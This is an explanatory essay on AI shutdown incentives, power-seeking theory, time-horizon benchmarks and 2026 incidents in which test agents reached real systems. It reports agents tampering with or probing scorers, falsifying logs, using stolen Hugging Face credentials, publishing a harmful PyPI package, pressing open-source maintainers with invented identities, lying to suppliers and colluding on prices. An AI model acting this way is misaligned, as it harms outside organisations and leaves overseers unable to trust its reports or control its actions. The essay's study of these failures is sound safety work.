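Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the robot carries it out regardless, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the person can stop it, the bad outcome becomes 0, and the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore gains 4 by letting the person control the switch, even if it has no rule requiring this and no special respect for human authority.

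### When the machine stops deferring

The robot gains by asking the person only because it is uncertain about the plan. If it were sure the plan was good, the person's decision could add nothing, and even a slight delay would be a reason not to ask.

People also make mistakes. Suppose the robot gives the plan a probability *p* of being good, and the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. Letting the person decide is then worth 10p − 10e, and acting regardless is worth 20p − 10. The robot does better by deferring only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*. With a person who is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the values are:

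| Robot's probability that the plan is good | Acting regardless | Letting the person decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.90 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| 0.95 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.4 |

The more confident the robot is, the more reliable the person has to be for it to keep deferring. This is a problem when the robot's confidence is unjustified, as in an example from Russell's *Human Compatible*. A robot called Robbie is certain from the start that his owner, Harriet, values a paperclip at between 25 and 75 cents, but she actually values it at 12 cents. As he observes her choices, he becomes more and more certain that the value is 25 cents, the closest one he considers possible. He then stops asking permission and no longer lets her turn him off.

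Russell argues that designers should give some probability to every logically possible preference, including preferences about things nobody has thought to list. He knows of no working machine that does this.

In *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*, a review of Russell's book, Turner discusses a further difficulty. Even a machine that ruled nothing out might eventually learn all it could from observing people, and would then have no reason to defer to them. AI safety researchers call this problem *fully updated deference*. Turner allows that it may be harmless if the machine has learned people's true preferences. But people would most want a working off switch when they suspected that the machine had learned the wrong preferences, and a mistaken machine might be just as confident as a correct one.

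Russell doubts that simply forbidding the machine to disable its switch would work if the machine still had an incentive to stay on. A robot told to fetch coffee without disabling its switch could obey the instruction but surround the switch with a moat full of piranhas so that nobody could reach it.

The off-switch game also assumes that the machine cares about the person's benefit, which is much of what designers are trying to achieve. An agent that aims for a passing score may instead be uncertain about how the scorer works, and it can reduce that uncertainty by investigating the scorer, without deferring to anyone.

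### The Hugging Face attack of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was one of several that year that reached real organisations. The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research. METR and Redwood Research are AI safety organisations.

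OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to use a specified flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of data, called a flag. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be exploited with the specified flaw. This was unintentional, and an agent given one of these targets could pass only by cheating.

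OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some of them found a way to leave messages for one another. Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read the records of their work and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. OpenAI was not running such a check, and as far as the investigators know, the agents could have passed just by submitting the flags. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to deceive or tamper with the scorer they expected.

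The attack grew out of this effort. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day agents gained access to private data and ran their own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 active on the message board during the attack.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the scorer worked rather than stealing answers. They had an AI model examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. The primary motive was understanding or gaining access to the scorer for about 60 per cent, and finding solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 per cent. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications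 in detail, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to separate.

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One of them reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators describe only one agent that refused outright to take part, because it judged the activity malicious. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but went on using the stolen credentials. A third vetoed another agent's proposal to email the owner of a private dataset, calling it social engineering, and the other agent complied. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting people, but none that did.

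At least 20 per cent of the agents whose records the investigators studied expressed an interest in altering those records, and about 7 per cent falsified some entries. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small tests. The agents' stated purpose was to deceive the automatic scorer, but people also rely on these records to investigate incidents.

### What the investigators could examine

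The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and read records the company supplied. They were not paid, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for the analysis. OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information from their report, though they say any removal important to their conclusions is disclosed in the text. They could not question the internal model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. Their remit excluded similar message boards that had appeared in training since May, as well as the question of how training had produced this behaviour.

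The investigators received about 1,300 agent records, many of them millions of words or word-pieces long. They estimate that these cover a bit over 90 per cent of the activity on the message board, so missing records are probably a smaller weakness than their reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, since the same model had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes, often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and might have misled the investigators without their noticing. Its judgement matters a lot for the percentages given for motives, but little for the number of agents or whether the attack happened.

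The incident supports the claim that capable agents will investigate and try to tamper with the process that scores them if they can reach anything that seems connected to it. It does not show how often agents would do this in ordinary work, because these agents were taking a hacking test, many had impossible tasks, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off some of GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards.

It also does not show that the agents were maximising their own reward. Many wanted to pass without doing the task, which fits half of Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. But some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Several of these thought they were already disqualified and had little to lose, while others spent time giving help that brought them no benefit. One researcher noted that the agents' training had included collaboration in some settings, which may partly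 explain this.

A few agents ended their own runs early, under pressure from others, so that the group could learn what the scorer did after an agent had finished. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think some outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. Some of them simply noted that their access had failed and waited for it to return.

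## What changes when a goal is pursued for a long time

An agent that can reach its off switch has a reason to interfere with it only if it expects the gain to outweigh the effort and the risk of provoking the people in charge. The gain depends largely on the agent's horizon, meaning how far ahead its goal extends. An agent that has to answer one customer's email gains almost nothing from staying switched on for another year, but one that has to raise a shop's sales over the whole year loses nine months of working time if somebody stops it in March.

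### What an off switch is worth to an agent

Suppose an agent earns 1 unit at every step. Before each step there is a 0.001 chance that someone shuts it down for good, and at the start the agent can remove that chance by spending 20 units. If it leaves the switch alone, it is still running at step *t* with probability 0.999ᵗ. Over *N* steps, it can therefore expect to earn

0.999 + 0.999² + … + 0.999ᴺ = 999 × (1 − 0.999ᴺ)

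Without the risk it would earn *N*, and the difference is what the off switch costs it.

| Steps | Expected earnings with the switch working | Expected loss from shutdown | Worth spending 20 units? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.95 | 0.05 | No |
| 100 | 95.1 | 4.9 | No |
| 1,000 | 632 | 368 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 999 | 9,001 | Yes |

The agent has the same goal in every row, but it has no reason to touch the switch over 10 or 100 steps and an overwhelming reason over 10,000. Touching the switch becomes worthwhile at 207 steps. The expected loss from shutdown grows quickly because a longer run contains more chances of a shutdown and leaves more to lose at each one. For short runs, this loss is roughly 0.001 × N²/2, so doubling the length quadruples it, while the amount the agent gives up to remove the risk stays at 20.

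A long horizon also makes risky attempts worthwhile for the agent. Suppose it may fail when it tries to tamper with the switch, and that people shut it down at once if it does. Over 1,000 steps, the agent gains from trying only if its chance of success is at least 65 per cent, but over 10,000 steps, 11 per cent is enough. If a step lasts an hour, 10,000 steps take about 14 months, close to the year that the shop's owner has in mind.

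An agent's horizon is how far ahead it counts rewards, which can be much shorter than the time it runs. An agent may run indefinitely but discount later rewards. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the same risk of shutdown lowers the present value of this agent's rewards by about 9 units, which is less than it would give up to remove the risk. With γ = 0.999, the loss is about 500 units. A customer service program that runs for years but treats each conversation as a separate task also has a short horizon.

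The same arithmetic applies to any purchase that raises later earnings. A tool that costs 20 units and raises earnings by 1 per cent pays for itself after 2,000 steps, and the shop's owner would be pleased if the agent bought it. Owners want agents with long horizons because such agents invest and plan. But the reasoning that leads an agent to buy the tool also leads it to disable its off switch, unless its objective or a limit on what it can do separates the two. The example assumes that nothing does, since the agent cares only about its earnings. If it also gave enough weight to the owner's ability to stop it, it would leave the switch alone however long its horizon.

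### Why a long chess game is harmless

Pursuing a goal for a long time is not dangerous in itself. AlphaZero pursues one result throughout a chess game, but even if the game lasted ten times as long, no move could stop someone from unplugging the computer.

In the worked example, this removes the option of giving up 20 units to interfere. An agent that runs for 10,000 steps still expects to lose about 9,000 units to shutdown, but it cannot prevent the loss. A long horizon can therefore make interference worthwhile only for an agent whose actions can affect the switch or the people who control it.

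An agent with a short horizon has little to gain from preventing its own shutdown, but the other problems of acting in an open environment remain. If it has wide access, it can still delete a company's files in one step. It may also tamper with its score, as o1-preview did when it rewrote the board during a single game.

### A theorem about keeping options open

The worked example covers a single goal and uses invented numbers. Omohundro made the much broader claim that almost any goal would lead to such behaviour. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the first formal theory of when this is true. Its lead author, Alex Turner, later argued that training with rewards does not by itself make a system want reward.

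They describe an environment as a *Markov decision process*. It has a finite number of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities that a given action in a given state leads to each next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. The power of a state *s* is, roughly, how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

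POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from *s*. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in *s*, because the agent had no choice about it. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave then has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, the power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

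The central proof works by swapping rewards between states, and it does not assume that the agent has human-like fear or ambition. Suppose an agent must eventually settle in one of four states, one of which is being switched off, and aims to maximise its average reward in the very long run. Any four different rewards can be assigned to these states in 24 ways. Being switched off gets the highest reward in six of them, and in the other 18 the best policy avoids being switched off. Whenever being switched off has the highest reward, swapping its reward with another state's makes staying on the better choice.

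Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. They keep the rules and replace the game's score with other reward functions. Under most of these, the player does best by not getting caught right away, because a dead player stays in one final state while a living one can still reach thousands of others.

The theorem requires the environment to have the right symmetry, so that the states available after one choice include a copy of those available after the other. The horizon also matters, as it did in the worked example. The result about shutdown applies to agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to γ = 1. When γ = 0, an agent looks only at the next reward. In the main example of Turner and colleagues, the choice that leads to more options then has no advantage if rewards are drawn independently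 from the same distribution.

"Power" also has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary speech. Pac-Man seeks power by running away from ghosts, which threatens nobody. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they do not prove it, and they say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies disempower other agents. They also give an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions.

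### Random goals and trained systems

The theorem describes optimal policies, which complex trained systems do not follow. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that real agents usually see only part of their environment, but they expect the main conclusions to carry over. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli partly showed this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which replaces optimality with a weaker condition. The condition is that changing a system's parameters can redirect it towards different outcomes, and that more parameter settings lead to the larger set of outcomes. Many imperfect decision-making methods satisfy it.

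That answers the objection about optimality but not the one about randomness. "Most reward functions" means most of the mathematically possible ones, and developers don't choose a reward function at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good one, but think it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow challenges the *instrumental convergence thesis*, the claim by Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that agents with very different goals will seek many of the same means, such as survival and resources. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He accepts random goals for the sake of argument and finds that much less follows from them than the thesis claims.

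Gallow first points out a gap in the usual argument, which is that something can help an agent achieve its goals without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his own ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and might fail. Similarly, in the first two rows of the worked example, removing the risk of shutdown has some value over 100 steps, but less than the agent would have to give up for it. Gallow also argues that we can't assume acquiring resources would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence like Sia, because a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, and we don't know what Sia wants.

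He then shows that if Sia has two options and her desires are random, she is equally likely to prefer either. This seems to contradict the swapping proof, but the two results make different assumptions about what goals can be about. Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states, so an agent that ends up in a given state has no preference about how it got there. Gallow lets Sia care about everything that differs between two courses of action, including the choice itself. If she wants to calculate digits of π, she may also prefer not to interrupt the calculation to fight anyone.

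Gallow finds some biases when Sia has more than two options or makes several decisions in a row. She tends to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, or allow more choices later. Suppose she is offered a different prize on each of five days and may take only one. If her desires are random, she takes the first prize about one time in five, because each prize is equally likely to be her favourite.

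But a preference for further choices differs from a preference for staying alive. In another of Gallow's cases, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Roulette leads to more possible plans, so if her desires are chosen at random, she is much more likely to prefer it. Gallow concludes that the biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's view that creating a superintelligence would by default end in catastrophe.

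Even the bias he considers most plausible is in dispute. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so does not fail to take the means to any goal it has. They may be right about rationality, but this gives limited comfort. A system that ranks its actions by expected sales will still rank "let someone change my goal" low when it chooses.

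Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss Gallow's result and say that the strength of convergence arguments is still being investigated. They also observe that wanting power to some extent need not lead to extinction. For example, a state may seek power without destroying its competitors, perhaps because it gives some weight to the people living there.

Gallow's criticism succeeds against the claim that almost any conceivable goal makes an agent dangerous. It is weaker against the shop example, because the owner did not choose the agent's goal at random. Money, access and continued operation all help an agent "increase sales over the coming year", and they help with many other goals that people would pay an agent to pursue. For such an agent, the argument depends only on the arithmetic of the worked example and the premises that the agent really plans for its goal and that nothing else in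 its objective outweighs that goal. No theorem about random goals can settle whether trained systems satisfy those premises, and Gallow calls for careful empirical work on what goals future systems will have.

### The difficulty of testing a long-term planner

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, that there is no good way to test some agents before using them. Their co-authors include Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. The paper is about *long-term planning agents*, systems that prefer whichever plan they expect to do more for a given goal over a long period.

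Some researchers argue that an agent pursuing a goal for a long time has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control if it gets the opportunity. If a tester gives a real opportunity to an agent capable enough to succeed, the tester and perhaps everyone else are at risk. If the tester withholds the opportunity, good behaviour proves little, because even an agent seeking control would behave well while it had no chance of gaining it. The tester might stage a fake opportunity, but a sufficiently capable agent may recognise it and behave well until a real one comes.

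Since tests are unlikely to reveal the danger, Cohen and colleagues propose that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. In the paper's abstract, they also propose mandatory reporting. The proposal covers only long-term planning agents above some level of ability, so it would not affect chess programs or most current software.

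The argument depends heavily on "sufficiently capable". Less capable agents do reveal bad tendencies in tests, as o3 did when it cheated in METR's experiments. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fall between these two levels of capability. OpenAI learned a good deal from that test, but the test was unsafe because it harmed another company. Many of the agents also adapted their behavior to a check they expected the scorer to make. An agent that does this to pass a hacking test could do the same in a test of its honesty.

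Developers could reply that they can study an agent without giving it opportunities, for example by examining its internal workings or by testing a series of weaker versions and watching for a trend. Either method would weaken the dilemma if it worked reliably. Testing weaker versions would work only if the change from showing a tendency to hiding it were gradual enough for someone to notice.

A ban also has to define which systems it covers. This is hard to do by horizon, because the same language model can answer one email or run a shop for a year, depending on its instructions and the software around it. Osogami (2025), in *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences*, proposes regulating agents by how far they operate on their own. Autonomy is easier to observe than a horizon, but a program can carry out a long series of actions without planning far ahead.

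### What METR's time horizons measure

METR's *time horizon* measures the difficulty of the tasks AI agents can complete, although people often cite it as evidence of how long agents can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model is predicted to complete with a given reliability, usually 50 per cent. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, averages the times of those who succeed, and fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a time horizon of 12 hours might therefore work for only two or three hours, and it may have no goal that lasts beyond the task.

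The figures have risen quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite METR introduced in January 2026 would take a person eight hours or more, so few tasks could distinguish the strongest models. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

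*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models do worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Running a shop for a year involves many decisions that call for judgement, and no program can mark them as right or wrong the same day.

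Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, while difficulty climbs steadily above that range. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The trend is better established than any single horizon, because the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

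Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is a low standard for an agent with a payment card. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that agents manage much shorter tasks there than the benchmark suggests. He adds that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

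In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its original tasks were unrealistic. None of the tasks involved other autonomous agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalized mistakes. These omissions matter particularly for the argument about instrumental goals, because an agent has most to gain from acquiring resources or avoiding interference when resources are scarce and people or other programs can get in its way. A rising time horizon shows that models are getting better at the sustained work a long plan requires, but it provides little evidence about whether they would use that ability to protect themselves.

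### Agents left to run a business

Trials in which an agent pursues one goal for weeks or months give more direct evidence of what changes over time. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had language models run a simulated vending machine. The model orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee. None of these tasks is difficult on its own, but a full run takes more than 20 million tokens.

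The best models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Some models forgot orders or assumed that a delivery had arrived when it was still on its way. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not find the stock it expected and decided to close the business. When the simulation kept charging the $2 daily fee, the model tried to report the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. These breakdowns did not cluster around the point when the model's working memory filled up, so forgetting cannot fully explain them.

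*Project Vend* (2025) describes how Anthropic and Andon Labs then had Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, told customers to send money to an account that did not exist, and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. It once claimed that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The shop lost money. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to agree to customers' requests.

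An agent steadily pursuing profit would have refused those discounts. Claudius repeatedly lost track of its goal, and so did the models that broke down in the simulation. In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models with better tools and stricter procedures mostly stopped losing money, but staff could still talk them into bad deals. Anthropic also added an AI manager to keep Claudius disciplined. The manager approved far more requests for lenient treatment than it refused, and the two agents sometimes exchanged messages about eternal transcendence through the night.

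Andon Labs ran Claude Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a year of running a vending machine business. The model started with $500 and finished with about $8,000 on average, well above the previous best of about $5,500. It also promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, and it lied to suppliers to get lower prices. In a version with competing machines, it arranged with its rivals to keep prices up. The model pursued its stated goal steadily, at the expense of honesty and fair competition, which the goal did not include.

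The instructions encouraged some of this behaviour, since they told the model to do whatever it took to maximise its balance after a year. Opus 4.6 also seems to have realised at times that it was in a simulation, so it might treat real customers better. It had no off switch to disable, and its dishonesty was limited to the business it was running. But the confusion that ruined earlier runs also kept those models from pursuing profit consistently. Fixing that confusion makes an agent better at running a shop, and also better at carrying out a long plan that its owner would not want.

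## Mistakes that cannot be undone, and tests that reached real systems

The customer whom Claude Opus 4.6 cheated out of a refund existed only in a simulation, and the next run started over with $500. AlphaZero's training also relied on being able to start over, since a lost game left nothing behind except information about which moves to avoid. An agent in the real world learns from its errors too, but somebody bears the consequences, possibly someone who never agreed to take part, such as the gym member who lost first place on the waiting list.

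### What a reset is worth

Suppose the shop's agent is considering a new automatic discount. There is a 90 per cent chance that it will raise profit by $1 a day, or $365 over the year. There is a 10 per cent chance that customers will find a way to exploit it and cost the shop $5,000 before anyone notices. If the agent could try the discount in a perfect copy of the shop and keep it only if it worked, the experiment would be worth

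0.9 × 365 = $328.50

In the real shop, it is worth

0.9 × 365 − 0.1 × 5,000 = −$171.50

The agent learns the same thing with or without a reset, so the reset is worth $500, the expected cost of the bad outcome. If that cost fell on people outside the shop, an agent that counted only the shop's profit would ignore it and run the experiment.

An agent cannot improve without trying unfamiliar actions. *Safe exploration* is the problem of letting it do so while keeping it away from disastrous ones. Robotics researchers had already worked on this when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, presented it as a general problem for AI safety. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop into an electrical socket. Simple learning methods explore by occasionally picking a random action or by assuming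 that untried actions are good, and neither method distinguishes dangerous experiments from safe ones.

If only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, they can forbid them. A drone flying high above the ground can try odd manoeuvres, because a person or a more cautious program has time to take over. People can also approve risky actions in advance, if there are few enough and the agent can wait. These remedies work only if somebody knows roughly where the danger lies, which is hard to know in an open environment. Language-model agents also keep exploring after training ends, as Andrew's assistant did with the gym's booking system.

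### How small error rates add up

If an agent makes a serious error with probability *p* at each step, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in *N* steps is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 steps, an agent has a 63 per cent chance of making at least one error over 1,000 steps. To keep that chance below 1 per cent over the same run, its error rate could be no higher than about 1 in 100,000.

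People can achieve some of this by reversing the agent's errors rather than preventing them. If they notice and reverse 99 per cent of its errors in time, the rate of lasting errors falls a hundredfold. The table shows the chance of at least one lasting error for an agent that errs once in 1,000 steps.

| Steps | No errors reversed | 90% reversed | 99% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
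| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

In practice, errors are rarely independent, because an agent that has misunderstood its situation will probably make the same mistake again. For a given average error rate, this clustering means that more runs finish without any error, but the runs that go wrong contain repeated errors.

Some errors are easier to reverse than others. During a hacking exercise in 2026 that was supposed to be simulated, Claude Opus 4.7 deleted a user's account from a real company's live system. When Anthropic replayed the run and questioned the model about its authority, the model listed the deletion among the things it should not have done, and said it had probably removed a real record. A company can restore a deleted account from a backup if it has one and learns that the account is missing. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three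 real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), such exercises affected three organisations, and the two that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. The model had also downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories, which a backup cannot undo.

### The dilemma of rehearsal

Because an agent's mistakes in the real world can do so much harm, testers should run it in a test environment first. If they isolate that environment, they leave out much of what makes the real world difficult, and a capable model may notice that its surroundings are fake. Connecting the agent to real websites and software makes the test more realistic, but also lets its mistakes affect real people.

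Cohen and colleagues objected to testing long-term planners because such agents might hide what they would do. The dilemma of rehearsal arises even when an agent hides nothing, because the agent may be wrong about whether it is in a test or the real world.

Testers often compromise by building convincing fakes. Anthropic pointed out in July that hacking exercises commonly include realistic details, so looking real is not clear evidence that a target is real. A model that has practised on many realistic fakes has some reason to treat the next realistic system as fake too.

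A model might also learn habits in settings where its actions have no consequences and keep them in the real world. Anthropic looked for such habits in the training of Claude Mythos 5. In about one in 4,000 training episodes, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation and that reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour was therefore acceptable. In most of these episodes, the model was operating a computer through its screen, and a flaw in the task had made the intended solution unavailable. The model tried other approaches instead, such as fabricating data and guessing large numbers of passwords.

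It is uncertain whether these habits carry over to the real world. Anthropic also tracked a milder pattern, in which models recognised a rule and argued their way around it, and found that it did not become more common during training. The company could not identify a single cause for Mythos 5's later behaviour. A separate experiment gives more reason to worry that the habits do carry over. Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in settings that encouraged reward hacking, then gave it a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The variant carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the eight other models Anthropic tested did so. The experiment shows a habit spreading from one artificial setting to another, but it does not show that the habit would spread to the real world.

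### Four exercises that reached the internet

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own records. On 30 July 2026 it announced that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In August it found a fourth case, from January.

All four cases arose in exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. In each exercise, a model had to break into a machine to retrieve a flag, much as in the test behind the Hugging Face attack. The instructions described a fictional scenario and stated that the model had no internet access, but did not specify which systems belonged to the exercise. A configuration mistake had actually given the models internet access. The models ran without the filters that restrict hacking in Anthropic's public products.

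Claude Mythos 5 went to the greatest lengths. It read in the exercise's documents that a user at the fictional company would install a certain software package. No package of that name existed on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so the model set out to publish a harmful one there. It took hundreds of actions trying to register an account, and at one point looked for money to buy a phone number. PyPI removed the package within about an hour of publication, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One company's system leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the company's live database.

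Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. Anthropic later showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to other copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79 per cent of the pieces came from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly reached that judgement after only 1 per cent of its actions.

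The researchers then tested whether the model's stated belief had affected what it did. They restarted the run from chosen points, changed what the model saw, and counted how often it took the same kind of action. When the model was about to commit to the package, stronger signs of a real internet raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. But the model went outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of replays whether or not it saw those signs.

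Telling the model plainly that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, but in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model in 90 per cent of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier.

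Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. In four separate runs, it attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as its fictional target's. When the researchers interrupted replays of one run to ask about the company, 89 per cent of the model's answers identified it as real. However, in 75 per cent of its answers to another question, the model described itself as authorised. When asked who had authorised it, it answered every time that nobody had.

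Extra evidence that the company was real made no difference to this model, which still accessed the company's system in about two-thirds of replays. A notice on the system forbidding access cut the rate to 23 per cent, and nearly all of that access was read-only. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut the rate to zero.

The third model was an unreleased model that Anthropic used for research. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model went looking for it on the internet. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided it was a complete replica. It then broke into neighbouring systems, which it took for targets set up for other competitors. Eventually it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope, and stopped.

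In July, Anthropic treated this as an encouraging sign, because nobody had prompted the model to stop. In replays from the same moment, however, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. When the instructions allowed it to end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

The fourth model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, had tried to do that. It had accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised this, and used a command that should have ended the task. The command failed because of another configuration mistake. The model tried to give up seven more times, but it also searched for other routes and broke into an outside organisation's machine, which it assumed was part of the exercise.

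Anthropic changed its interpretation of these cases. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, and said the models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken the real internet for a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. It now blames recklessness in pursuing the task and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. It also reports weak evidence, from tools that examine the models' internal workings, that Mythos 5 was less sure it was in a simulation than it claimed.

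### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

In the Anthropic cases, nobody had meant the models to reach the internet. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had deliberately connected its agents to the internet because they needed to download tools and it wanted to measure what they could do with the resources of a capable human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

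AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

AISI had told the agents to solve the challenge but had not told them to use the open internet only to fetch tools, or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such instructions. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended scope. But agents went beyond that scope even in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

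In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent people messages and files to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run the code. One agent left public notes offering to collaborate, and later agents found them and reused its accounts.

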